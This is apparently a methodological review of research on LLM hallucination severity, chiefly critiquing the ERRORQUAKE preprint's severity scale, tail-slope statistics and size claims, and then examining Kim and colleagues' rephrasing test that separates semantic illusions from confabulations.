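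The sampling makes the bottom row plausible. If Wang had drawn the same number of answers from each of the five levels between 2.0 and 4.0, the top two levels would hold 40% of the band, and the definitions alone would give a fabrication share of 40%, close to the 39% he reports. The match may be a coincidence, because his strata probably followed the judges' scores, and the judges were often harsher than people, so equal strata would not have produced equal numbers of human scores. But the published figures don't rule out that the sampling produced the 39%, and the last column shows that fabrications could be 39% of the more serious errors in ordinary use, or 2%.

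Wang draws a stronger conclusion, that "What makes an error severe is not degree but kind." For the step from 3.0 to 3.5, this follows from how the scale works. Below that step, it is at best half supported, because retrieval errors become rarer but the paper doesn't show what replaces them.

### Overlapping bands, missing counts and shared raters

As printed, the bands share their end points, so an error at 1.0 belongs to both the lowest and middle bands, and one at 2.0 to both the middle and top bands. This overlap matters because the scale is coarse and raters in the pilot preferred whole numbers. If errors at 1.0 count as low and errors at 2.0 as high, the middle band contains only level 1.5, which the pilot's expert seldom used. If errors at these levels count in both bands, the three bands are not separate groups, and the limits worked out above no longer hold exactly.

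The paper also gives no count or confidence interval for any band, but the uncertainty can be roughly estimated. The sample has at most 519 errors, and at most 55% of them are in the top band, so that band has at most 287. With 287 errors, the 95% interval around 39% is about 6 percentage points either way. With 100 errors, it would be nearly 10. The real number is lower than 287, since some answers that the judges rated as wrong must have been correct. The 39% is therefore only a rough figure, but the difference between 71% and 14% for retrieval errors is far too large to be chance.

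The more serious problem is that the same people judged severity and kind, so each judgement can influence the other. A rater who has just given an answer 4.0, a level whose description contains the word "fabrication", is unlikely to then label it a retrieval error. Likewise, a rater who has spotted an invented statute knows to score it towards the severe end of the scale. High agreement between the raters doesn't rule this out, because all three used the same scale.

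Averaging the raters' scores can spread the effect below 3.5. Suppose two raters think a false citation gives the wrong law and score it 3.0, while the third thinks it is invented and scores it 3.5. The average is 3.17. If the bands use average scores, some answers fall just below the fabrication levels because one rater thought they were fabricated.

Using separate groups of raters would avoid most of this problem. One group could score how bad each answer is on a scale that never mentions invention, and another could label the kinds of error without seeing the scores. If fabrications were still concentrated among the most severe errors, the finding would no longer depend on the wording of the scale.

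### Whether inventions deserve the highest grades

The circularity may not be a mistake, since someone might deliberately put fabrications at the top of the severity scale on the grounds that a reader can correct a wrong detail but not an invention. Someone who reads that *Brown* was decided in 1945 can use the case's name to find the right year in seconds. But if the case is the non-existent *Ellery v. Marston County School Board*, the reader can't correct the claim because no true version of it exists.

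Finding out that a case does not exist can also take a while, because a search that finds nothing may only mean that the name has a typing error or that the database is incomplete, so a careful reader has to look elsewhere. *Legal Hallucination*, a paper on automatic citation checking, notes that lawyers, clerks and judges still check citations largely by hand, and that this can take significant time, especially when the case is not real.

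On this view, Wang is free to decide what matters, and the scale records that decision. A study can still measure how often each model fabricates and whether some models fabricate more than others at the same overall error rate. But the link between fabrication and severity can't count as a discovery, because it was the starting point.

The decision is also disputable because Wang's scale would rate many misgrounded answers at 3.0, below every confident invention, while Magesh and colleagues consider such answers potentially more dangerous than invented cases.

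Fabrications also differ greatly in how much harm they can do. *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of models that read Indian outpatient prescriptions, sorts unsupported content into three tiers by its likely effect. An invented drug is in the top tier because it can harm the patient directly. An invented lab test is one tier lower, and invented details about the prescriber are in the lowest, which the benchmark describes as "wrong, not dangerous". All three tiers consist of fabrications, so if ERRORQUAKE's raters had graded by consequence, some fabrications would have been rated near the bottom, and the 0% in the lowest band could have been higher.

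*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) supports Wang's order, describing fabricated attribution as clinically the most dangerous type of error. It was also the rarest, making up only 6 of the 59 hallucinations that experts confirmed. About two thirds were changes to a numerical threshold or to the strength or logic of a recommendation. Six cases are too few for a firm percentage, and the models in that study answered from a set of medical guidelines, which leaves less room for invention than a question without a source text. Still, the worst kind of error need not cause the most harm overall. If altered thresholds are ten times as common as fabrications, they could cause more total harm even if each one is much less harmful.

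### Other scales that put invention at the top

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) used a scale similar to ERRORQUAKE's in *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, which tested models that answer questions about images. They generated 800 pictures in which the thing asked about was missing or unreadable, such as a name badge with a blurred name, and asked for it in five increasingly insistent tones. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 5. Declining to answer gets 1, and reporting something that is in the picture gets 2. A hedged guess at the name gets 3, a confident name gets 4, and a confident name with invented details, such as the colour of the lettering, gets 5, labelled "Elaborate Fabrication".

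Here too, the scale defines a more severe error as a more confident and elaborate invention. This does no harm, because Jiang and colleagues don't use the score to find out which kinds of error are severe. None of the pictures contains a correct name, so practically every wrong answer is an invention, and the score measures how far the invention goes. The team also counts separately how often models invent anything. ERRORQUAKE is flawed because it uses a scale of this type as evidence about how the kind of error relates to its severity.

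*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of AI tools that answer questions about documents, used an older three-degree scale from Rawte and colleagues. The top degree, "alarming", covers content that is completely fabricated or fundamentally distorted. The lowest, "mild", covers questionable superficial details added to otherwise correct information. Such details may well be invented, so on this scale a fabrication can be mild and a badly distorted fact can be alarming. A result like Wang's would be more informative on a scale built this way. However, a single author did all the labelling in this study, so the scores were not checked against another person's judgment.

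### How people and models grade the same errors

Severity is hard to judge even when its definition is settled. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 25 university students to rate image descriptions in Chinese, each with one wrong detail. The error was in a person's gender or age, or in the colour or type of a piece of clothing. In the paper's example, a man in a yellow shirt plays tennis, and the false versions change the man to a woman or a boy, or the yellow shirt to a purple shirt or a yellow coat. The researchers made each error by changing a single Chinese character, so that the errors were as alike as possible in form.

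The students rated quality on a slider from 0 to 100 and did not know in advance that every description contained an error. They saw either the picture or a correct description for comparison. Descriptions with the wrong gender got the lowest ratings. Compared with these, ratings were higher by about 10 points for the wrong colour, about 26 for the wrong age, and about 31 for the wrong type of clothing.

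Under ERRORQUAKE's categories, all of these would be retrieval errors. A 31-point spread within one kind suggests that kind alone doesn't make an error severe. The comparison is limited because people wrote these errors deliberately and the facts involved, such as the colour of a tennis shirt, have little consequence. But it shows that ordinary readers make large distinctions between errors of one kind when they have no grading scale to follow.

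People's rankings also vary between experiments. In an earlier version of the experiment, by van Miltenburg and colleagues in 2020, participants judged colour errors to be worse than gender errors, and clothing-type errors worse than age errors. Sun and colleagues suggest that the setting may explain the difference, because the earlier participants worked online and saw the correct description next to the picture. If such small changes can reorder four simple kinds of error, the detailed instructions in ERRORQUAKE probably had a large effect on its scores.

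Four language models then rated the same descriptions. Like the students, they all gave their lowest ratings to gender errors. The largest disagreement was about colour. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models treated a wrong colour as no worse than a wrong age, while the students considered it much worse. Only ByteDance's Doubao reproduced the students' order, and only when it compared texts without the picture. Even then, it treated some of the errors as closer in severity than people did. Sun and colleagues attribute the disagreement about colour to processing in the human brain that models lack, but their experiment didn't test that explanation.

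Rank correlation, the usual measure of agreement, hides this. On the text-only descriptions, the correlation between the models' ratings and the students' ranged from 0.75 to 0.83, which most researchers would accept for an automatic grader. But a model can agree well with people overall and still be consistently wrong about one sort of error. This kind of mistake matters most for Wang's question, because a judge that consistently rates inventions as more or less severe than people do would distort the pattern he wants to measure. His rank correlation of 0.89 between judges and people doesn't address this problem, since it compares whole models and not kinds of error.

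The judges in ERRORQUAKE were also too severe in general. An expert reviewed 340 answers that the judges had scored 2.0 and found that about a third deserved 0.0 or 0.5. The shares in the three bands come from the human study, so the judges' severity does not affect them directly, but it does affect which answers got into that study and how many of the 519 were errors at all.

### The standing of the preprint

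Wang, an independent researcher working alone, posted the paper on Zenodo as a preprint on 2 June 2026, without peer review. It ends with the checklist that the machine learning conference NeurIPS requires from authors, so he probably wrote it for submission there, but the checklist doesn't show whether the paper was accepted.

The ERRORQUAKE paper acknowledges that questions written by a language model may differ in phrasing and difficulty from those people would write. This could influence the mix of errors. If a model tends to write questions with one short answer, such as a date or a name, a wrong answer will often be a wrong detail. A request for a list of relevant rulings gives more room for invention. The paper also notes that about 35 answers per model are too few for precise estimates about any one model, and that the study covers no proprietary models.

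Wang mentions a "full 186,521-item human-consensus scoring", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The appendix he cites for it contains only results from the automatic judges, and one person scoring that many answers at one minute each would need more than 3,000 hours. The shares discussed here are based on the 519 answers, the only set for which he describes human raters scoring the answers of many models.

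Two entries in the list of references also don't match the published literature. He cites "Beyond accuracy: Measuring the severity of LLM hallucinations" by Asgari and others as earlier work on severity, and lists it in the 2025 proceedings of EMNLP, a conference on language technology. A web search and a search of a large preprint server found no paper with this title. The closest match was *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) by a different author, which concerns risky medical advice. Neither search covered the proceedings' table of contents, so the paper may still exist.

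The other entry is clearer. It combines the authors and subject of one paper with the name of another. It attributes "DAHL: Domain-specific hallucination decomposition for legal LLMs" to Dahl, Magesh, Suzgun and Ho, at EMNLP 2024. Those four did publish an article on legal hallucinations that year, but it was *Large Legal Fictions*, in the *Journal of Legal Analysis*. The real *DAHL* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of hallucinations in biomedicine.

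The wrong reference doesn't change any measurement, and its cause is unknown, but it is a reason to check the rest of the paper. Outsiders can't easily do that while the ratings are missing from the Zenodo deposit. No replication or published critique had turned up by early October 2026, four months after the deposit. A full replication would need new raters and a neutral scale. A table of the 519 answers by severity level and kind of error would take much less work and would show how many of the fabrications fell below 3.5.

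## Model size and severe errors in 21 open-weight models

Wang also claims that larger models have heavier severity tails, meaning that their errors become rare more slowly as severity rises, and he attributes this to a shift from retrieval errors towards fabrications. His counts don't support the claim about tails. The larger models look worse mainly because he measured them over a different part of the severity scale. The judges gave severe scores to fewer of the larger models' answers, although flaws in the judging make it hard to say how many fewer.

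### How the severity slope works

The measure comes from seismology, where the Gutenberg–Richter relation describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude rises. In Wang's version, *N* is the number of errors at severity *m* or above:

$$\log_{10} N = a - b\,m$$

If the slope *b* is 1, errors at 3.0 or above are a tenth as common as errors at 2.0 or above. If it is 0.5, they are about a third as common. A small *b* therefore means a heavy tail. Wang estimates it from the average severity of all errors at or above a cutoff:

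$$b = \frac{0.434}{\text{mean severity} - \text{cutoff} + 0.25}$$

The 0.434 is the base-10 logarithm of *e*, and the 0.25, half a step, corrects for scores that come in steps of 0.5.

For each model, Wang chooses the severity cutoff above which the errors best fit the relation, as long as at least 30 errors remain. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the cutoff is 0.5, so the slope is calculated from all 5,548 of its errors, which have a mean severity of about 0.98. For Ministral-14B the cutoff is 2.5, which leaves 231 of 5,700 errors, with a mean severity of about 2.69.

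$$b_{\text{DeepSeek}} = \frac{0.434}{0.98 - 0.5 + 0.25} \approx 0.595 \qquad b_{\text{Ministral}} = \frac{0.434}{2.69 - 2.5 + 0.25} \approx 0.99$$

These two models are Wang's main example of equal error rates with different tails. But DeepSeek's slope mostly reflects how its mild errors are spread, while Ministral's covers only the severe end. If DeepSeek's slope held all the way up the scale, the model would make about 19,000 errors at 3.0 or above per million questions. In an earlier run on 4,000 questions, for which Wang published counts at each level, DeepSeek's rate was 4,261 per million and Ministral's was 4,260. Each rate is equivalent to about 17 answers, so the two models are practically equal at the level Wang calls catastrophic.

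Applying the formula to those counts gives the slopes both models would have had with the same cutoff.

| Shared cutoff | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| 3.0 | 1.41 | 1.28 |

DeepSeek has the heavier tail at 2.5 but the lighter one at 3.0. The comparison at 2.5 uses only 44 and 73 answers, and the gap is about one standard error.

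The cutoff changes the slope even for models with identical errors. Suppose each step up the scale has half as many errors as the one below. The formula gives a slope of 0.59 with a cutoff of 0.5 and 0.81 with a cutoff of 3.0. With the higher cutoff, only three levels remain, so the mean can't rise far above the cutoff and the slope is steeper.

### Why the link with size changes sign

Wang compared slope and size in 14 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3.2 was not included because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. With individual cutoffs, the rank correlation was −0.56, so larger models tended to have smaller slopes and thus heavier tails. In the 4,000-question run, the correlation was −0.69 with individual cutoffs but +0.84 with a fixed cutoff of 1.5 for every model.

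The cutoffs vary with model size. On the full set of questions, five of the six dense models with up to 9 billion parameters had a cutoff of 3.0. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma-2-27B had a cutoff of 0.5, and they have the two smallest slopes of the 21 models. So a correlation between size and slope partly reflects how the cutoff varies with size.

Wang reports the reversal and interprets it to mean that larger models make fewer small slips, but that a larger fraction of their errors are catastrophic fabrications, which only a high cutoff reveals. If he were right, the correlation should be negative whenever all the models share a high cutoff. Recalculating the slopes from his counts gives correlations of about +0.1 at a cutoff of 2.0, +0.7 at 2.5 and +0.3 at 3.0. None is negative, although with 14 models the first and last are compatible with no relation.

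The comparisons within model families, which do use shared cutoffs, also go against the claim. Llama-3.2-3B had a slope 0.53 lower than Llama-3.1-8B, so the smaller model had the heavier tail. This was the only size comparison within a family to reach statistical significance. Gemma-3-12B also had a lower slope than Gemma-3-27B (*p* = 0.057).

The evidence for the correlation of −0.56 is also weaker than Wang states. He gives a *p*-value of 0.006, which fits the older correlation of −0.69. For −0.56 and 14 models, the *p*-value should be about 0.037, which he reports elsewhere for an identical correlation. When he controls for error rate, the correlation shrinks to −0.20 and is no longer significant.

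Wang also cites a stronger correlation of −0.86, from the human raters' scores for 11 dense models. These scores cover only about 35 answers per model, so a rule requiring 30 errors above the cutoff would leave almost no choice of cutoff. He drew those answers from set severity bands, which partly determines how severe each model's sample is. He doesn't say which cutoffs he used or whether he corrected for the sampling, so the −0.86 can't count as independent confirmation.

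### Shares of errors and rates of errors

The claim of a shift towards fabrication is based on the raters' labels. Retrieval errors made up 44.7% of errors in models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and fabrications made up 29.2% in models with 24 billion or more. Wang doesn't report the fabrication share for small models or the retrieval share for large ones, so neither kind can be compared directly across sizes. Both figures are higher than the averages for the whole sample (35.9% and 21.6%), which is consistent with the shift he describes, and he reports that the overall mix of errors differs significantly with size.

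A model can fabricate less often than another even if fabrications make up a larger share of its wrong answers. If one model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong and 20% of those wrong answers are fabrications, it fabricates 100 times. If another gets 200 of 1,000 wrong and 30% are fabrications, it fabricates 60 times.

The judges' counts in the 4,000-question run show how often severe errors occurred, including those at the two fabrication levels, 3.5 and 4.0.

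| Model | Wrong answers | At 3.0 or above, per million questions | At 3.5 or above, per million questions | Share of wrong answers at 3.0 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.0% | 52,915 | 13,357 | 11.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.7% | 62,742 | 22,205 | 16.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 9,750 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Ministral-14B | 58.6% | 4,260 | 752 | 0.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.0% | 5,801 | 1,009 | 0.9% |
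| Seed-OSS-36B | 56.8% | 6,032 | 754 | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 4,261 | 501 | 0.7% |

Gemma-3-4B makes 44 times as many errors with a severity of 3.5 or above as DeepSeek-V3.2, or about 86 answers compared with 2. Severe errors are also a smaller share of the larger models' mistakes. Among the 14 dense models, every model with up to 9 billion parameters has a higher share of its errors at 3.0 or above than any larger model. By these counts, Wang's claim is wrong about both the rate of severe errors and their share of all errors.

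The human sample could still contain many fabrications by large models, because he selected answers by severity. Drawing two answers at 3.5 or above from each model would take all of DeepSeek's answers at that severity in that run, but only about one in 43 of Gemma-3-4B's. The 29.2% therefore can't be read as the share of a large model's ordinary mistakes that are fabrications.

### Missing judges and overcalls

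In the table, Gemma-3-4B gives far fewer wrong answers than DeepSeek-V3.2, which has more than 160 times as many parameters. That would be odd for factual questions, and the scoring probably explains much of the gap between the small and large models.

Two judges were supposed to score each answer. Wang averaged their scores if they were within one point of each other, and otherwise used a third judge and took the median. But the second judge often failed to return a score for the smaller models' answers. In the 4,000-question run, only 95 of Phi-3.5-mini's answers got two scores.

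A missing judge lowers the measured error rate, because an answer with two scores can count as wrong if either judge finds a fault. It also makes high final scores more common, because an answer with two judges usually needs a high score from both. Together, these effects make a model appear to make fewer but worse errors, as the small models do here.

The scores give a good idea of which models this affected. Judges rarely use half steps, so a 1.5 often comes from averaging a 1 and a 2. For 16 of the 21 models, between 46% and 57% of all scores of 1.5 or higher are exactly 1.5. The share is only 2% to 13% for the same five small models that got a cutoff of 3.0: Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and EuroLLM-9B.

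Without them, nine dense models remain, and the correlation between size and slope is about +0.6 at a cutoff of 1.5 and +0.1 at 2.5. With so few models, these values don't show a clear relation, so the reversal to +0.84 is poor evidence that larger models have *lighter* tails. Among the nine, severe errors (3.0 or above) still become somewhat less frequent with size, though not steadily, from 9,750 per million for Llama-3.1-8B to 6,032 for Seed-OSS-36B.

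The judges also often overcalled, rating answers clearly worse than a human expert would. Of the 340 scores of 2.0 that the expert reviewed, 63 were debatable and 114 (33.5%) were overcalls. Some of the overcalled answers were correct but full of caveats. Others rounded a number differently from the reference answer or called a ruler "emperor" instead of "king" when he had used both titles.

The problem was worse at higher severity. In the 100-answer pilot, the expert gave a score of 2.5 or higher to only 18% of the answers that the judges scored that high. The published percentages imply that this was 2 answers out of 11. Wang points out that the judges caught every answer the expert considered severe, but there were only two at this level. The rates per million in the table are therefore probably several times too high.

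Overcalls would distort comparisons between models less if they affected all models equally. Wang found overcall rates from 15% to 55% for individual models, but with 20 answers per model, chance alone could produce about that much spread. He also found that judges overcall long answers more often, so a wordy model may look worse than a terse one that makes the same mistakes.

### The 85 pairs of models

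Wang presents a different result, one that doesn't depend on size, as his main finding. He looked for pairs of models whose error rates differ by less than 5 percentage points but whose 95% confidence intervals for the slope don't overlap. By the judges' error rates, about 120 of the 210 possible pairs meet the first condition. He reports that 31 pairs meet both conditions with the judges' scores, and 85 do with what he calls human-consensus scoring.

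Nobody can check the 85, because they depend on 186,521 consensus scores whose origin the paper doesn't explain. Those scores can't all come from the three raters' study, which covered only 15 of the 21 models. The paper reports slopes of 0.655 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.122 for Ministral-14B as human-consensus results, but both match the judges' slopes from the 4,000-question run to three decimal places. The DeepSeek-V3.2 slope is also below the lowest slope in the human study, 0.72.

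The 31 pairs have a documented source but use individual cutoffs. Using the same cutoff for every model, Wang found 22 pairs at 1.5, 38 at 2.0, 27 at 2.5 and only 2 at 3.0. So some models with similar error rates have different slopes over the same range, but hardly any do among errors of 3.0 or above, where there are few answers to compare.

A simpler test avoids slopes and compares how many answers scored 3.0 or above. After correcting for the number of comparisons, 58 pairs with similar error rates differed significantly, and 76 did at 2.5 or above. This is the best support for Wang's general point that models with similar error rates can differ in how severe their errors are. But some of these pairs probably match a model scored mostly by one judge with a model scored by two, and he doesn't give the fixed-cutoff or count results without the affected models. He did repeat the original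 slope comparison on the 15 models with two scores for at least 80% of their answers, and found 28 pairs.

The ranking of models by slope also depends heavily on the number of severity levels. Merging the nine levels into seven produced a ranking whose rank correlation with the original was 0.43, and merging them into five reduced the correlation to 0.16. Wang concludes that people must use the full scale. But the half steps often come from averaging two different scores, so part of the ranking may reflect how often the judges disagreed.

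### What the theorem proves

Wang also presents a Non-Reducibility Theorem, the first part of which is that two models can have almost the same error rate but arbitrarily different slopes. Wang proves this by fixing the share of wrong answers at, say, 40% and distributing those answers across the severity levels in two different ways. The result is correct but unsurprising, because an error rate doesn't measure how severe the errors are. It would hold even if every existing model had the same slope.

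The second part states that when a group contains models with similar error rates but different slopes, a model's identity gives information about its slope beyond what its error rate gives. Wang reports 1.56 bits of this information for his 21 models. But each model has exactly one slope, so its identity always determines its slope. The figure only measures how much slopes vary among models with similar error rates, and it would also be positive if random numbers replaced the slopes.

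The theorem shows that an error rate can't substitute for a measure of severity. Whether *b* is a good measure, and whether real models differ on it, are empirical questions. Wang reports that error rates leave 64.5% of the variation in slopes unexplained, but some of that unexplained variation comes from measurement noise and different cutoffs.

### Differences between subject areas

Finance had the heaviest tails, with an average slope of 0.841, and law had the lightest, at 1.023. Wang had expected areas such as law to have the heaviest. The order differed widely across models, with a Kendall's coefficient of concordance of 0.108 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

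A light tail means only that severe errors are rare compared with milder ones. A model could invent many rulings and still have a light tail if it made even more small mistakes about real ones. The result therefore gives no reason to trust a chatbot more on law than on finance.

### Evidence from other studies

Other recent studies mostly find that larger models make things up less often, but that the improvement is uneven. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests, most of which were impossible to fulfil as written. Some were for an algorithm that violates a known mathematical limit, and others were for a plausibly named but non-existent software package. For theoretically impossible requests, the rate of made-up solutions fell from 84% in models with up to 7 billion parameters to 32% in models with at least 80 billion.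 For non-existent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%.

As a result, non-existent packages and features made up roughly 45% of the small models' failures and 60% of the large models', calculated from the published rates, even though the large models invented them less often. The same difference between share and rate matters for Wang's claim. But the study can't show a shift from retrieval errors to fabrications, because it counted only ungrounded answers, not ordinary mistakes about real things.

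A larger model was also not always more reliable. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest in the study, went along with all 22 requests for non-existent JavaScript and Rust packages. The 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss each failed on 46% of all the requests. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found a similarly irregular pattern when it asked models about things that did not exist. On the study's shortest documents, Llama 3.1 fabricated answers to 40% of such questions at 8 billion parameters, 50% at 70 billion and 27% at 405 billion. Model family mattered more than size, and GLM 4.5 fabricated only 1%.

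*KGHaluBench* (2026), which separates kinds of factual error, points in the opposite direction to Wang. It compared models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with larger proprietary ones. The share of answers that failed to recognise the person or thing asked about fell from 55% in the smaller models to 12% in the larger ones, while wrong details fell by only about a quarter. The larger models' remaining errors were therefore more often wrong details about the right subject, which are retrieval errors in the sense used here. The share of answers with two or three false facts also fell, from 53% to 19%. Proprietary models differ from small open ones in much more than size, so size may not be the whole cause.

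Calderon and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, and a growing share of the remaining errors were failures to recall stored facts. If models invent answers mostly when they have nothing stored, larger models should do so less often. This is a guess, because the team didn't sort wrong answers into retrieval errors and fabrications.

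In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a company preprint on long answers, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than small ones, but their errors were more clustered. An unsupported claim raised the risk that the next claim would be unsupported by a factor of 1.08 in the small models and 1.71 in the larger ones, which seems to support Wang. But the risk after a *supported* claim fell from 74% to 29%, so the risk after an unsupported one must have fallen too, from about 80% to about 50%.

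A model with more knowledge can also give more wrong answers if it seldom declines to answer. In 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger and more heavily tuned models of that time avoided fewer questions than earlier ones and often gave wrong answers instead. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models answered more questions correctly but were not consistently better at declining the ones they couldn't. GPT-5 answered 39% of the 6,000 questions correctly and about 49% wrongly, while Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but also only about 22% wrongly.

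## Rephrasing the question to test whether the model can reach the fact

Rewording a question that a model got wrong can show whether the model could have answered it correctly. If a model dates *Brown v. Board of Education* to 1945 but gives 1954 when someone rewords the question, it could retrieve the right year. Kim and colleagues built a test on this idea and applied it to questions that two small models had answered wrongly. For roughly six in ten of those questions, some rewording or change of settings produced the right answer. However, a lucky guess can pass for knowledge in this test. The test also divides errors differently than Wang does, so it doesn't confirm his link between the kind of error and its severity.

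### The labelling rule

The test starts from a question that the model has answered wrongly. The researchers ask it again under many conditions, each combining a paraphrase, an instruction (such as "Output only the answer") and a decoding setting, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. The paraphrases have to keep the meaning and add no hints. The label then depends on all the answers together:

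1. If any answer is correct, the error is a semantic illusion.
2. If no answer is correct but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, the label is expressed uncertainty.
3. If every answer is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, the error is a confabulation.

Both names come from the study of people. In the classic semantic illusion, people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's. Confabulation is a clinical term for the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in memory.

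Here are three invented sets of answers to the question of when the Supreme Court decided *Brown*.

| First answer | Answers to four rewordings | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 1945, 1952, 1954, 1945 | Semantic illusion |
| 1945 | 1945, 1950, "I don't know", 1945 | Expressed uncertainty |
| 1945 | 1945, 1950, 1945, 1945 | Confabulation |

Someone who asks only once gets the same wrong year in all three cases. If the model answers any rephrasing correctly, the error counts as a semantic illusion, even if the model says "I don't know" to other rephrasings. The error counts as a confabulation if every answer is wrong, whether or not the answers match.

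The labels also depend on how many rewordings the researchers try. If a fifth rewording in the bottom row produced "1954", the confabulation would be relabeled a semantic illusion. The reverse can't happen, because a correct answer still counts even if later answers are wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their confabulation rate as an upper limit on the share of facts that the model can't reach.

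### The experiment and the stability of the labels

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, two public collections of factual questions with short answers. A language model wrote 30 paraphrases of each question, and the researchers checked them. Combining these with three instructions and five decoding settings gave 450 conditions per question. The researchers also labelled the questions a second time with a fourth instruction, which ended "If uncertain, say: I don't know".

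To find out how many paraphrases the test needs, they drew smaller sets from the 30 and compared the resulting labels with those from the full set. With ten paraphrases, agreement (kappa) was about 0.8. Agreement levelled off similarly for three other models. The labels were also fairly stable across decoding settings. Llama's answers matched word for word only 34% of the time, but its labels matched 85%.

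The kappa is somewhat inflated because the ten paraphrases are part of the set they are compared with, and using all 30 would guarantee perfect agreement. The labels become stable as more paraphrases are added from one pool, but another pool might produce different labels.

It makes sense that ten paraphrases find most semantic illusions but not all. For the median semantic illusion, 17% of Gemma's rewordings and 13% of Llama's produced the right answer. If each of *n* rewordings independently has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one correct answer is

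$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With *p* at 0.13, this comes to 75% for ten rewordings and 98% for thirty.

### One admission of doubt changes the label

The extra instruction had a much larger effect than extra paraphrases. Without it, 36% of the wrongly answered questions were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. With it, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions hardly changed, at 64%. The study's standard prompt asked for the model's "best guess", which probably explains the low 2%. The measured confabulation rate therefore depends heavily on whether the prompt says the model may decline to answer.

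Because the rule requires only one "I don't know" among hundreds of answers, it can label a question "expressed uncertainty" even if the model answered the original wording with a confident falsehood. If both rounds of labelling used the same questions and original prompt, at least 30 of the 32 percentage points come from questions labelled as confabulations in the first round, meaning the model's first answer was wrong and showed no doubt. Kim and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident error, so those first answers were hallucinations by their own definition.

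This weakens one of their main findings. They report that existing hallucination detectors score expressed uncertainty highest, and they count this as a failure because expressed uncertainty isn't hallucination. But the detectors worked from the original question, and in the second round most of the answers flagged under this label were confident errors that the detectors were right to flag.

### Detecting and correcting each type of error

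The team re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The table gives average results for the methods that rely on signs of uncertainty, such as hedged wording or disagreement between repeated answers. "Corrected" is the share of detected errors that the method turned into right answers.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
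| Missed, without the "I don't know" instruction | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Missed, with it | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Corrected, without it | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Corrected, with it | 2% | 30% | 0.4% |

The two types of error differ most clearly in how often they were corrected. The methods fixed about 30% of semantic illusions and almost no confabulations. A single overall score would not show this difference. If a method detected both types equally often, the first-round figures imply that it would correct about 20% of all errors, and more than nine tenths of the corrected errors would be semantic illusions.

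Methods that supply outside knowledge did better on confabulations, correcting about 20%. That is still low if the model is only missing a fact. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added knowledge often isn't what the model lacks.

The results for detection are less clear. In the first round, the 14 detection methods taken together caught confabulations slightly less often than semantic illusions, but the uncertainty-based methods caught confabulations slightly more often. The 50% miss rate in the second round covers only the 4% of questions that were still confabulations, and it varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

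The team defines confabulations as errors that survive rewording and then finds them hard to correct, which might seem circular. They answer that the correction methods didn't use the paraphrases or the labels, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't reword anything. This defence is fair but incomplete, because the label "semantic illusion" means that the model sometimes answers correctly when something about the request changes. Almost any method that makes it answer again should therefore fix a few of these errors. The team doesn't report how much better the methods do than simply asking the question again.

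*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with a different test. The paper counted a fact as known only if the model consistently answered a direct question about it correctly, and as unknown only if the model consistently failed. It then used other prompts with the same meaning to provoke errors about the known facts. Steering, which alters the model's internal activity as it answers, removed up to 22% of the errors about known facts but less than 8% of those about unknown ones.

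The two studies identify different errors, though. The known facts in *HACK* are ones the model normally gets right, whereas the typical semantic illusion is a question it gets wrong in at least five of six rewordings.

### Lucky guesses

Suppose a model has stored only that the Supreme Court decided *Brown* in the 1950s, and picks a year from that decade at random each time it is asked. It has a one in ten chance of saying 1954. By the formula above, the chance that it says 1954 at least once is 65% over ten rewordings and 96% over thirty. With thirty rewordings, the test would almost certainly label the error a semantic illusion, even though the model never stored the year. On average, 10% of its answers would be right, which is close to the median of 13% for Llama's semantic illusions.

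Real guesses are less random than this. At low temperatures (settings that reduce randomness in the output), a model tends to repeat the same guess. The number of possible answers also varies, with far more for a person's name than for a year within a known decade. Even so, the rule cannot distinguish a model that guesses well from one that has stored the fact but seldom produces it.

Kim and colleagues don't control for luck. They do check that the paraphrases give nothing away, by comparing how probable the model finds the right answer *A* after a paraphrase *V* and after the original question *Q*:

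$$\Delta I = \log P(A \mid V) - \log P(A \mid Q)$$

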